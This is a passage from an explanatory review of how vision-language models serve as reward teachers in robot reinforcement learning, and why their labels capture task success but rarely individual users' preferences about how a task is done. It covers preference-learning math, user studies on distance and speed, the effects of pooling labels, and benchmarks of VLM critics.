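# Can vision-language models teach robots what individual people prefer?

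## What does a vision-language teacher do, and what counts as an individual preference?

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a reward function scores what happened, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's policy (the learned rule by which it chooses actions) to raise the score. Someone has to supply the reward function, which is hard for household work. A programmer can write a formula for how far a drawer has slid open, but a formula for a well-folded cloth has to track many points on the fabric, and no obvious formula exists for serving a meal the way a particular person likes it.

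Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead of the formula. A person watches two attempts and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward function to many such answers. The method can need thousands of comparisons, more than most people are willing to make, so researchers have begun to use vision-language models (VLMs) to make them. These models take images or video together with text and answer in text. A robot trained this way can learn only what those answers contain, so it may learn its task without learning anything about the person it will serve.

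### Learning a reward from comparisons

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one robot attempt, or in a part of it. Take two of them, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$. A preference label $y$ records which is better: 1 for $\sigma^1$, 0 for $\sigma^0$, and some third value if they are equal. The reward model $r_\psi$, usually a neural network with adjustable weights $\psi$, gives a score to each moment $s_t$ of a trajectory. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the labels:

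$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t^1)\right)}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$. It depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' totals. If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. If $\sigma^1$ totals 2 and $\sigma^0$ totals 1, it is about 0.73.

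Training adjusts $\psi$ to make the actual labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,y \log P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] + (1-y)\log P_\psi[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1]\,\right]$$

In the example, a label that favours $\sigma^1$ gives a loss of 0.31 and a label that favours $\sigma^0$ gives a loss of 1.31, so a contrary label changes the scores much more than an expected one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize this learned reward. The improved policy produces new trajectories, the teacher labels some of them, and the loop repeats.

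In this basic scheme, the reward model learns about the user's wishes only through the labels. If the labels never depend on gentleness, the loss does not train the reward model to score a gentle movement above a rough one, unless gentleness correlates with something the labels do depend on.

### Inside the VLM teacher

A VLM teacher is a VLM whose judgments of robot behaviour replace a person's as training feedback. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built the version that later work copies or modifies. The researcher writes one description of the goal, for instance "to open the drawer". A simulated robot starts with a random policy, and the program stores images of what happens. At intervals (every 4,000 steps on the drawer task), the program draws 40 random pairs of images and asks the VLM three questions about each pair: what the first image shows, what the second shows,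 and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The VLM answers in free text.

In a second query, the model reads that text and answers 0 if the first image achieves the goal better, 1 if the second does, and −1 if the text is inconclusive or describes no difference. The program discards the −1 answers, adds the rest to its stored labels and updates the reward model with the loss above. It then rescores every step the robot has taken so far, and policy training continues. When Wang and colleagues asked for the label in one query, without a separate analysis step, success fell on three of the four tasks they compared.

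This method works for teaching tasks. With Gemini-Pro (2023) as the teacher on six tasks and GPT-4V (2023) on cloth folding, it outperformed every rival method of getting rewards from pretrained models. On every task except cloth folding, it also did at least as well as training on labels computed from the benchmark's own reward function.

The prompt template is the same for every task except for the goal. The seven goal texts mention a drawer, a ball, a cube, a pole, a cloth, a rope and a container of water, and no input mentions a user. Each "trajectory" is a single still image. In the three tasks with a simulated arm, the researchers made the arm transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object. This is sensible for judging whether a drawer is open, but it also removes the arm from the image, and a user would care about how the arm moves. The VLM here is a clear example of a generic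 teacher, one that receives the task and nothing about the user.

One result shows how little the VLM's labels depend on how the robot does a task. In a task where the arm must get a cube into a hole, the VLM was given the goal "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", and the policy trained on its labels outperformed the one trained on labels from the official reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the official reward was the problem, since it also rewards the robot for grasping the cube, which is unnecessary if the robot pushes it, while the VLM's labels favored neither method.

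A generic teacher is not quite neutral about manner, though. Reinforcement learning maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time, so a policy that reaches the high-scoring picture sooner collects more. Other things equal, that is a push towards haste, which nobody requested and which a cautious user would dislike. (This follows from the arithmetic, not from a measurement.)

Newer models are still given the same question. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna (2026), again with a transparent arm, and wrote goal texts that focus on drawer displacement, door angle and button depression. When they reran RL-VLM-F with this model and a small number of queries, the policies did not reliably achieve even plain success, opening a drawer in 92% of trials, closing a door in 39% and pressing a button in 28%.

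In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explicitly define the label in terms of progress, and the teacher should abstain when there is no clear difference in progress or too little evidence. They tested five open models from 2025, from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL families, on pairs of frames from a single demonstration. For frames at most five steps apart, the models abstained 76% of the time and were right in 62% of the remaining cases. For the widest gaps, they abstained 28% of the time and were almost always right. These are good results for recognising progress, but if two attempts have got equally far and one is rough and the other gentle, a teacher that follows its instructions will abstain and the program will discard the pair.

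Some researchers ask vision-language models (VLMs) for ratings instead of comparisons. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, show Gemini-1.5-Pro (2024) one trajectory at a time and ask for a grade such as bad, average or good. Their method, ERL-VLM, addresses several weaknesses of comparisons, which carry little information, double the input, and may lead a VLM to invent a difference between two equally bad attempts. But nearly every attempt early in training is bad, so ERL-VLM has to balance its samples across the grades. It also uses a loss that tolerates wrong labels better than cross-entropy does.

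The method outperformed the others on six of seven kinds of task. On a real arm, it succeeded at opening a drawer 60% of the time, compared with 37% for training with a reward only at the end of each demonstration. But the grade still measures the same thing as the label did. The prompt for simulated kitchen tasks defines "good" as completing the task and "bad" as failing to complete it, so a robot that slams the fridge shut gets the same grade as one that closes it softly.

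### Four things a person may want from a feeding arm

Roboticists who work on personalisation usually separate what a robot does from how it does it. *TacStyle* (2026) distinguishes tasks, such as pushing a door, from styles, such as pushing it slowly or forcefully as the user prefers. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses the term "execution preferences" for preferences about how a task is performed, which may depend on the user or the context. This division is useful but too coarse here, because everyone agrees on some aspects of how a task should be done, and a particular household also has its own preferences about what the robot should do.

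*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried an assistive feeding arm with ten volunteers. The arm carries food on a spoon to a seated person's mouth, and task success means that the food gets into the mouth.

Beyond that, there are shared standards, such as the spoon not spilling or knocking against the teeth. Nearly everyone wants these, so a designer can build them in without asking diners.

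Social norms are a community's expectations about how to behave around other people. For example, the arm should wait while the diner is talking, and it should not hover in front of the diner's face or reach across a guest's plate. Norms vary by country and setting, but someone who knows the community can guess them without knowing the diner.

An individual preference is a wish about how a task is done on which reasonable users differ. For example, some diners want the spoon to come slowly while others find that maddening, and some like a straight path while others find it alarming and ask for a curve. Knowing what people in a community generally want doesn't show which of these a particular user prefers. Individual preferences also include household conventions, which are rules particular to one home, such as serving the soup before the bread, keeping the blue spoon for yoghurt, or putting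 the bowl back on the tray and never in the sink. These conventions are often more about where things end up than how they are moved.

Whether something is a shared standard or an individual preference depends on whether people would disagree about it, and the same physical quantity can involve both. Nobody wants a robot to thrust a spoon at their mouth at full speed, so an upper limit on speed is a shared standard. Below that limit, diners prefer different speeds, so the choice is an individual preference. An experiment showing that a teacher penalises dangerous speeds therefore does not show that it can identify the speed a particular diner prefers.

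A single label also has to combine all four wants. Suppose one attempt is slow and loses a drop of soup, while the other is brisk and clean. Choosing the better one means weighing pace against tidiness, and the right balance depends on the diner. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) addresses this by letting human annotators name their own axes of preference in plain language, instead of giving one verdict of better or worse.

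### Not told, cannot see, cannot infer

Suppose the diner wants the spoon to come slowly, and the VLM teacher's labels do not favour slow attempts. There are three possible reasons.

The teacher's prompt may mention only the food and the mouth, not what the user prefers. The solution is to include a stated wish, which is the user's own words about the behaviour, such as "move slowly when feeding me".

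In another case, the prompt contains that wish but the teacher cannot see the relevant behaviour, because it receives only one still from each of the two attempts and both show the spoon at the lips. Rewording the prompt will not help, because the teacher needs video or a record of speed and force. The reward model can have the same limit. In RL-VLM-F, it scores one image at a time, and a single image does not show how fast the arm was moving.

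In the remaining case, the teacher has good video and a user profile, a general description of the person (age, personality, past survey answers) that does not state the preference in question. The teacher would have to infer, for example, whether a retired schoolteacher who enjoys conversation at the table wants the robot to move the spoon slowly. It may fail because it reasons badly or because the profile does not contain enough information.

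A vision-language teacher tends to fail on different preferences for different reasons. One photograph can show whether the bowl is in the right place, so a teacher that gets this wrong probably doesn't know the person's rule. A preference about pace can be stated in five words, but a photograph can't show how fast the robot moves. A generic teacher that works from single frames doesn't know the preferred pace and can't see the actual one, so its poor labels don't show how well it would do with a better prompt and a video.

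### The dispute over generic teachers

Sceptics argue that a generic teacher's labels convey little beyond task success, because its prompts contain nothing about the user and its labels record only which image is nearer the goal. Wang and colleagues add in *PrefCLM* that a teacher with images but no action data may miss smoothness and intent. Newer reward models trained on success and progress measure much the same thing.

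Their opponents reply that this is a limit of some prompts, not of the models. VLMs are trained on an enormous amount of human text and imagery, and Wu and colleagues credit them with "extensive world knowledge". On this view, a VLM already encodes roughly what careful or polite behaviour looks like, and the user can specify the rest in ordinary text. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) allowed for this early on in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, where their general formula for a VLM reward takes an optional context along with the task description and the image. They also found that larger models made better reward models, and expected most limitations to lessen as models got larger.

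The original experiments give some support to the claim that a teacher can be told what to prefer. The goal text for the water task was to bring the container to a red circle without spilling too many droplets, and the trained policy delivered the water without a spill. Because a researcher wrote the clause about spilling, the result is evidence that a written instruction can add a shared standard to the reward, but not that the VLM would have taken spilling into account without being told to.

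The evidence for unprompted common sense is weaker. Rocamonde and colleagues obtained their scaling result with CLIP (2021), a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, on a simulated humanoid that had to hold poses such as kneeling, so the result concerns recognizing a described posture. In *PrefCLM*, GPT-4o (2024) wrote scoring rules that led a simulated cheetah to run on two legs, whereas the benchmark's own reward had it hopping on one, so a language model can add criteria beyond task success. However, those rules worked on numerical states and actions, and a natural gait is closer to a shared standard than to anyone's individual preference.

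The two sides disagree partly because one describes the generic teacher as researchers have built it and the other describes the VLM as one might use it. Their real conflict is over shared standards and social norms, which general knowledge could plausibly supply, though only experiments can show whether it does. On individual preferences, the sceptics have the stronger argument almost by definition. A teacher can learn from general knowledge that diners differ over how fast a spoon should come, but not which pace this diner likes. The optimists' case there depends on what the user says, or on what the teacher can infer from other evidence about that person.

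## How much do people differ, and what does one shared teacher learn when they do?

A generic teacher's lack of information about the user would matter little if nearly everyone wanted a robot to move the same way. Roboticists and psychologists have tested whether people do for years, mostly in small laboratory studies with volunteers. The volunteers broadly agree that a robot should move smoothly and predictably and not come too close, but they disagree about how close is too close and about the style of particular movements.

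### Household motions and physical help

In 2026, Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera, of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, reported on how people want a robot arm to do short household jobs. A volunteer first demonstrates a job, such as putting a dish into a dishwasher. A program then computes versions of the motion that balance several objectives differently, and the volunteer explores them on a screen. The versions lie on a Pareto front, which means that a version can gain on one objective only by losing on another, so the choice depends on what the volunteer cares about. The preliminary study, which offered limited options, had 10 participants, and the main study had 20.

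Preferences differed between users and between tasks, although people generally wanted smooth motion. A news release from the publisher, ELSP, titled *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, reports that people preferred different styles for placing a dish and closing the dishwasher, and that the smoothness they wanted differed significantly between tasks. So knowing how someone wants one chore done may not help much with the next. Users also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves, so a recording of a person doing a chore is a poor guide to how that person wants the robot to do it. Twenty people are enough to show that preferences differ, but too few to estimate what share of the public wants each style.

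*Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) tested whether people notice when a robot follows their preferences. The participants were 30 able-bodied adults with an average age of 26. A robot offered them an empty spoon, fitted a shoe and helped them into a sleeved garment. Before each task, they chose the robot's speed (slow, intermediate or quick), how often it should speak, and one setting specific to the task. For feeding, that setting was how close the robot should come, from under 2 cm to more than 3 cm. The robot did each task twice. In two of the three tasks, one run followed the person's choices and the other deliberately went against them. In the remaining task, neither run followed them.

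Participants answered correctly in 72% of cases, either by identifying the run that had followed their choices or, when neither had, by saying they could not tell. The published frequencies imply 47 correct answers out of 60 when one run had followed the choices and 18 out of 30 when neither had. Some people insisted on picking a run even when they had visibly noticed no difference. Feeding was the hardest task to judge, with 67% correct, perhaps because the researchers had narrowed the range of speeds for safety.

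Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The mean was 4.02 for tasks in which the robot used their preferences in one run and 3.27 for tasks in which it used them in neither, a gap of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation based on the published frequencies. This is evidence that such choices matter to people, but it probably overstates how much less pleasant a generic teacher would make the interaction. The wording of the statement suggests that using preferences makes things pleasant, and the contrary run used settings that the person had rejected, whereas a generic robot might have used settings in between. Canal and colleagues do not report how many people chose each option, so their study shows that people can feel the difference but not how much their preferences vary.

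The people most likely to need a feeding or dressing robot may differ from one another more than healthy adults in their twenties do. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, ten people with disabilities took objects from a robot arm at five distances.

All ten people had to lean forward to reach the farthest position, but five flinched when the arm moved to the nearest. Of the eight people with usable reaction times, three reacted fastest at the two nearest positions and one at the farthest. Posture and reaction time don't directly measure preference, but they suggest that no single handover distance would have suited all ten.

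### Distance and speed

Proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, has better measurements of how much people differ. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022), 32 people walked down a corridor while a humanoid robot drove past them at 0.35 metres per second. The robot passed at nine distances, from 50 to 130 cm, and people rated their comfort on a seven-point scale after each pass. Distance accounted for about half of the variance in the ratings (η² = 0.50), a very large effect.

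At 110 cm, the mean rating was 6.65 with a standard deviation of only 0.64, so almost everyone was comfortable. At 50 cm, the mean was 4.12 and the standard deviation 1.75, so some people were at ease and others clearly were not. People therefore differ mainly in how well they tolerate a robot passing close to them. Homes have narrow hallways, so a household robot will often have to work at the distances where people disagree.

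Some of that spread comes from the procedure rather than the people. Ratings averaged 6.19 when the robot's passing distance was increasing and 5.64 when it was decreasing. Everyone did the increasing half first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of time. The scale's upper limit also reduces the spread of ratings at 110 cm.

Other studies found similar averages. In a second experiment, with an industrial robot, Neggers and colleagues found that comfort fell as the robot moved faster and that people liked being overtaken less than being passed. In *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots*, people rated a robot as more comfortable when it followed them at a larger distance (partial η² = 0.22).

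Warehouse workers also agree on a lot. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper brought together five small studies at Amazon, including focus groups with 24 workers. The workers wanted robots to stay 10 to 15 feet away, slow down near people, keep to a predictable line and give way to whoever had the heaviest load. A generic teacher could plausibly learn all of this. However, a group discussion tends to produce points the group can accept, and one researcher sorted the answers into themes, so the method is better at finding agreement than at measuring dissent.

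### Do preferences last?

A teacher can learn a person's wishes only if they don't change from one minute to the next. The best evidence here concerns distance from other people, not from robots. In a stop-distance task, one person walks toward another and stops when the distance starts to feel uncomfortable. *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial ‘Rough Sketch’ calculation* reports results for 30 people who each did the task six times. When the participants did the approaching, the correlations between their measurements were all above 0.929. They differed widely from each other, with a mean distance of 63.3 cm and a standard deviation of 25.2 cm.

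*The anisotropy of personal space* reports a similar result, with a correlation between two repetitions of 0.94 when participants approached the other person and 0.85 when the other person approached them. An individual's distance typically varied by 10 to 15 cm between repetitions. These tests show that people are consistent over a few repetitions, but they don't show whether preferences stay the same over a year.

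With robots, familiarity may also matter. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) cites numerous findings that people trust automated systems, including robots, more after repeated error-free interaction. If comfort grows along with trust, some of the differences between people when they first meet a robot reflect how they react to something new rather than lasting preferences. A robot that asked its owner's wishes only on the first day might then keep too far away from them later.

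### The ceiling for a teacher without a user input

Suppose 100 people will use a feeding arm, and 70 prefer a slow spoon while 30 prefer a fast one. A generic teacher compares a slow attempt with an equally clean fast one. It gets the same input whoever is eating, so its answer can't depend on the diner. If it always answers "slow", it matches the preference labels that 70 of the users would give, compared with 30 if it always answers "fast".

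Random answers do not help. Let $p$ be the share of users who prefer slow, and $q$ the probability that the teacher answers "slow". The expected share of users whose label it matches is

$$M = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its maximum is at one end, and the best any such teacher can achieve is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, or 70% when $p = 0.7$. A teacher that answered "slow" 70% of the time, as the population does, would match only 58% (0.49 + 0.09).

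The ceiling applies to comparisons on which users differ, and a test that also includes comparisons on which they agree can hide it. For example, 80% of a test's pairs might concern spills and collisions, where everyone agrees, and 20% might concern pace, where users split 70/30. A generic teacher could score 94% on this test without learning anything about any individual.

The loss grows when a person has several wishes at once. Suppose users split 70/30 on each of four choices, such as the spoon's pace, its distance, its path and whether the robot talks, and that the splits are independent. A robot that follows the majority on all four fully suits only $0.7^4 = 0.24$, or 24%, of users. It still satisfies 2.8 of the four wishes on average, so its average score looks respectable even though about three in four users have at least one wish unmet. The independence assumption is probably wrong,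 since a person who wants a slow spoon may also want a distant one. If the same 70% of users held the majority view on everything, the robot would fully suit 70%. If the minorities overlapped little enough, it could in principle fully suit nobody.

These splits are made-up examples, because none of the robot studies above reports a split of this kind. The stop-distance results allow a rough estimate from real measurements. If preferred distances follow a bell curve with a mean of 63 cm and a standard deviation of 25 cm, about 45% of people want a distance within 15 cm of the average. For the other 55%, the gap between the average and their preferred distance is larger than the amount their own preference usually varies. This estimate combines two studies of distance from humans, so it shows only the likely size of the problem. When a choice has no natural middle, as with tidying habits that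 differ from home to home, a robot can't even use the average as a compromise.

### When many people's labels go into one reward model

So far, the teacher has been a single judge. A company could instead pool labels from many people and fit one reward model to all of them, but that model can learn something other than what the majority wants.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analysed this for chatbots, which developers train with the same kind of comparison. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the labeller's identity and the criterion behind a label, since one person may choose the tidier attempt and another the faster one. Likewise, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* argues that binary labels in robot data "collapse many competing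 notions of quality into one ambiguous signal".

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal sampling of all pairs and a model that can give each option any score.

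Suppose the 100 users of the feeding arm now have three speeds to choose from. From best to worst, 55 users rank them slow, medium, fast, and the other 45 rank them medium, fast, slow. Slow wins 55% of comparisons against each of the other two speeds, so its average win rate is 55%. Medium wins 45% against slow and 100% against fast, for an average of 72.5%. Fast wins 45% against slow and 0% against medium, for an average of 22.5%. The reward model therefore ranks medium first, although 55 of the 100 users like slow best.

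Solving the Bradley–Terry equations for this example gives fitted rewards of about 0.53 for medium, 0 for slow and −0.99 for fast. They imply the following predictions:

| Comparison | Users who prefer the first speed | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Slow against medium | 55% | 37% |
| Slow against fast | 55% | 73% |
| Medium against fast | 100% | 82% |

The model reverses the preference in the first row because it has only one score for each speed. Everyone prefers medium to fast, and the model can fit that only by raising medium's score and lowering fast's, which puts medium above slow.

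The outcome also depends on which speeds the robot tries. If it never tries fast, the only comparison is slow against medium, and slow wins. Once the data include fast attempts, medium wins, even though users' preferences haven't changed. The proof assumes equal sampling, which is an idealisation because the robot's changing policy produces the attempts. The mix of attempts can therefore determine whose preferences the robot follows.

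A single judge that follows the majority on each pair would label slow better than both medium and fast, and medium better than fast. A reward model fitted to those labels ranks slow first, which gives 55 users their first choice and the other 45 their last. The pooled model's medium speed gives the 45 their first choice and the 55 their second. Whether medium is the kinder compromise depends on how much people mind. Slow is better if some of the 55 have trouble swallowing and could choke at medium speed, but medium is better if the 55 only slightly prefer slow and the 45 find it unbearable.

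Comparisons do not record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons with hidden context can't establish which option has the highest average benefit. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which benefits the majority slightly and greatly harms the students who needed it. If the disagreements behave like random noise of the same kind for every option, the fitted reward does rank the options by average benefit. That result doesn't cover a diner who consistently wants the spoon to come slowly, because such a preference isn't random noise.

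The problem also appears in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public set of chatbot comparisons, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, the model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both kinds of label did so 25.1% of the time, because its input didn't indicate which criterion was used for each label.

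Their remedy is to have the model estimate a spread of scores for each option instead of one score. Labellers probably disagree about an option with a wide spread, so a cautious designer can steer the robot away from it. For a feeding arm, a wide spread could help the designer see that people differ on pace, but it wouldn't show which pace a particular diner prefers.

### Why more labels and more judges do not help

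More labels make the estimate of the population more precise. If 700 of 1,000 labels favour slow, the fitted reward for slow exceeds that for fast by about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference. With 7,000 of 10,000, the difference is still about 0.85. Policy training then makes things worse for the minority, because maximising reward produces a robot that always moves slowly, even though 30% of users prefer fast.

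Having several vision-language models vote runs into the same limit. Voting removes errors when each judge is more often right than wrong about the same fact and their errors are independent. Suppose that each model answers "slow" 70% of the time, independently of the others. One model matches 58% of users, as above. The majority of three answers "slow" 78% of the time and matches 61%. With more models, the figure climbs towards 70% and stops there. All of them have seen the same two videos and the same prompt, and none has seen anything about the diner, so their combined answer can't depend on the diner either. (Voting can still be worthwhile for shared standards, where there is one answer to find.)

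For a single setting with a visible switch, it is reasonable to argue that 70% may be good enough for a generic teacher and that a person who dislikes the default can change it. This argument is less convincing for a learned policy with many small behaviors, and the user may be unable to reach the switch or explain what is wrong.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, group users with similar tastes and train one reward model for each group, as a compromise between one robot for everyone and one for each person. Each user marks a small set of movements as good or bad. The program assigns each user to the reward model that best fits their marks, refits each model mainly to its own group, and repeats. The designer chooses the number of groups. Kim and colleagues favor a small number because a manufacturer of, say, medical exoskeletons has to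 validate every policy it ships.

In four simulated locomotion environments with few and noisy labels, the method beat an existing shared-policy method on all three measures of social welfare. It also beat training a separate policy for each user, because a reward model trained on one user's few labels is unreliable. The preferences were simulated, so it is still unclear whether real people fall into such groups.

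The four independent 70/30 choices above allow 16 combinations of wishes. One policy for the most common combination suits 24% of users on all four choices. Adding four more policies, each of which departs from the majority on one choice, raises that to 65%, and suiting everyone takes all 16. But the gain depends on giving each person the right policy. Kim and colleagues can do this because their program records who gave which label. A pooled dataset leaves out that information, and a generic teacher never receives it.

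## Can a vision-language teacher judge how a task was done, and not only whether it was done?

Telling a teacher that a diner wants the spoon to move slowly helps only if the teacher can distinguish a slow attempt from a fast one. Most work on robot rewards has instead aimed at recognising how far a task has progressed. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), sorts the outputs of such models into scores for a single state, changes between two states, rankings, and small programs that calculate a reward. All four express progress towards the goal. Two large reward models from 2026 show how far models built to measure progress can also take account of how a task was done.

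### What RoboReward and Robometer score

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two open VLMs to watch a video of a robot's attempt and score it from 1 to 5. A 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal. A 3 means the robot made good progress but left a major requirement, or more than one requirement, unmet, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. The rubric in the labelling prompt includes the instruction to "judge only the final state without time limits", which excludes how the robot did the task.

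The training data have the same limit. Most of the examples start as successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot recordings. Lee and colleagues gave every original demonstration a 5, regardless of how the robot moved. To produce lower scores, they cut videos short or kept a video and changed its instruction. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot, which the robot had failed to do. Neither method produces two attempts that reach the same result in different ways but get different scores. Even the minor requirements that separate a 4 from a 5 concern the end state, such as whether a cloth is still under the object.

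The designers had good reason to score progress. In simulation, policies trained on learned progress scores improved almost as fast as policies trained on the true success signal, while learned judgments of success or failure worked much less well. On a real robot arm, training with the larger RoboReward model raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the rewards. The experiment did not measure how gently the robot opened the drawer.

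In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the Robometer model to estimate progress at each frame, detect success, and pick the better of two videos. The training rules produce no preference label for two complete successes at the same task. The researchers describe some of the training pairs as teaching the model to "distinguish execution quality", but the two attempts in those pairs share an instruction and differ in outcome or progress. An expert demonstration is preferred to a failure, and a more advanced attempt to a less advanced one. The remaining pairs compare the right task with a different task, or a normal video with a partly reversed one.

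Training also discards information about pace. Liang and colleagues reduce every training video to eight frames so that the model cannot use length as a sign of quality. For expert demonstrations, the progress label is the share of the clip that has elapsed. If the spoon follows the same path in two feeding demonstrations, one lasting 5 seconds and the other 20, each becomes eight similar pictures with labels rising from one eighth to one, and neither the input nor the labels distinguish them.

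The labels do reflect some shared standards of execution, because breaking them spoils the task. Liang and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 attempts, with failures that included drops and spills. Robometer's average F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.81, against 0.33 for GPT-5 mini (2025). Robometer may also have learned by accident to score shaky movement lower, because in one simulated part of the data, the researchers created failures by adding random noise to the robot's actions. But that part holds only 1,473 of more than a million trajectories, and eight frames show little shaking. Execution quality affects the labels of both models mainly when it changes how far the robot gets with the task.

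### Faults in attempts that succeed

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, tested whether a VLM could watch a robot reach its goal and point out what was wrong with how it did so. They took ideas for faults from public robot videos, existing datasets and their own experience with robots. They then acted out most of them in real homes with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper, which was safer and easier than using a real robot. In one video, the grabber bumps a pot of eggs towards the edge of the table while moving a spatula. In another, it spills orange juice on the way to a guest's glass.

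The collection has 175 videos of 51 tasks, grouped into 114 test cases. Each case includes two videos with the same fault, one good video, the instruction, and a list of the faults people had noted. The main critic was the January 2024 version of GPT-4V, which received up to 30 frames per video. Guan and colleagues also tried Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, which accepted only 16 images per conversation. They gave the models the task and asked for any undesirable, harmful or risky behaviour, without saying what the fault might be or who would be living with the robot. In effect, this tested how well a generic teacher could judge behaviour by shared standards.

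| Critic | Noted faults that it found | Criticisms that were valid | Faulty videos that it flagged | Good videos that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 69% | 62% | 93% | 6% |
| GPT-4V, after people checked its claims | 63% | 98% | 78% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 18% | 45% | 43% | 72% |

The first two columns are recall and precision on the faulty videos. GPT-4V's respectable recall is misleading because, as the last column shows, it also criticised 94% of the good videos. A robot that kept revising its behaviour until GPT-4V found no faults might never stop. Gemini was too lenient and passed more than half of the faulty videos.

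Most of GPT-4V's mistakes were about what had happened. Of its 262 criticisms, 116 contained a visual grounding error, describing an event that was not in the video. A smaller group of errors concerned causes. Only two criticisms were of something harmless in context, such as releasing scissors above a table when the person already had a firm hold of them. Even when GPT-4V caught a real fault, only 69% of its explanations were ones a robot could act on.

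To find out how much the grounding errors mattered, people checked each event GPT-4V mentioned and told it which ones had not occurred. The model mostly deleted the criticisms based on those events instead of looking for a better explanation, so precision rose to 98% while recall fell slightly. This result is an upper bound, since a real system would need another program to do the checking, and that program would make mistakes.

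In another experiment, Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's written account of each faulty attempt instead of the video, and it found and explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases. They take this as a sign that the model can recognise bad behaviour but is limited by its perception. The figure may overstate the model's judgment, since a person who writes that a vegetable jumped out of the pan has already picked out the event that matters.

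 One account even mentions the sound of a gas flame, which no frame could have supplied.

The comparison test comes closest to the job of a VLM teacher. Given a good video and a faulty one, GPT-4V chose the good one 95.6% of the time. When both videos had the same fault, it always labeled one perfect and the other flawed. It did the same about 96% of the time when the videos were a good attempt and its mirror image, even though the prompt included an example in which both attempts were fine.

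This tendency matters for individual preferences. By this benchmark's standards, a slow, clean feeding attempt and a fast, clean one are both good. A teacher with GPT-4V's tendency would probably choose between them by inventing a fault in one. If the invented faults were random, they would add noise that averages out over many labels. If they depended on something irrelevant, such as which side the arm came from, the reward model could learn that instead of the person's preference. Allowing the teacher to answer "equal" doesn't help if it never gives that answer.

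Criticism could still improve a robot's behaviour. In five tabletop tasks, a language model wrote the control program for a real arm and revised it after each of GPT-4V's comments. After one comment, the arm stopped offering scissors point first, and after about five rounds it stopped crushing bread. It never managed to lift a spoon cleanly out of a jar, because GPT-4V's comments mentioned that sauce had dripped on the counter but not that the arm should wait for the dripping to stop.

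These results support the optimists' view that VLMs can apply shared standards, at least where a fault is obvious. But the results are old, and GPT-4V's grounding errors are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would perform. Nearly everyone dislikes most of the faults the benchmark tests for, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a VLM can recognise a quality that some people want and others don't.

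### Choosing a path that fits a stated wish

*Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (Wu, Zhang and Brandão, 2026) tests vision-language models on preferences about how a robot moves. A user might want the robot to keep away from the window, pass between two pieces of furniture, or take a curved path instead of a straight one. None of these preferences is right or wrong in general, and the prompt states the user's preference explicitly.

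The researchers worked in simulated rooms reconstructed from real homes. For each start and goal, planning programs generated 50 varied paths, and a clustering program grouped similar ones and kept one from each group. A person then wrote a description that fitted only one of the remaining paths. This produced 558 problems, 126 with a robot driving through a room and 432 with an arm moving over a table. The VLM had to rate each path out of 100 for how well it matched the description and name the best match.

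Wu and colleagues tried four ways of showing the paths on the driving problems:

- One image showed all the paths as trails of coloured dots.
- Separate images showed one path each, and the VLM scored them in separate queries.
- One image showed all the paths, but the VLM first wrote a structured description of the scene.
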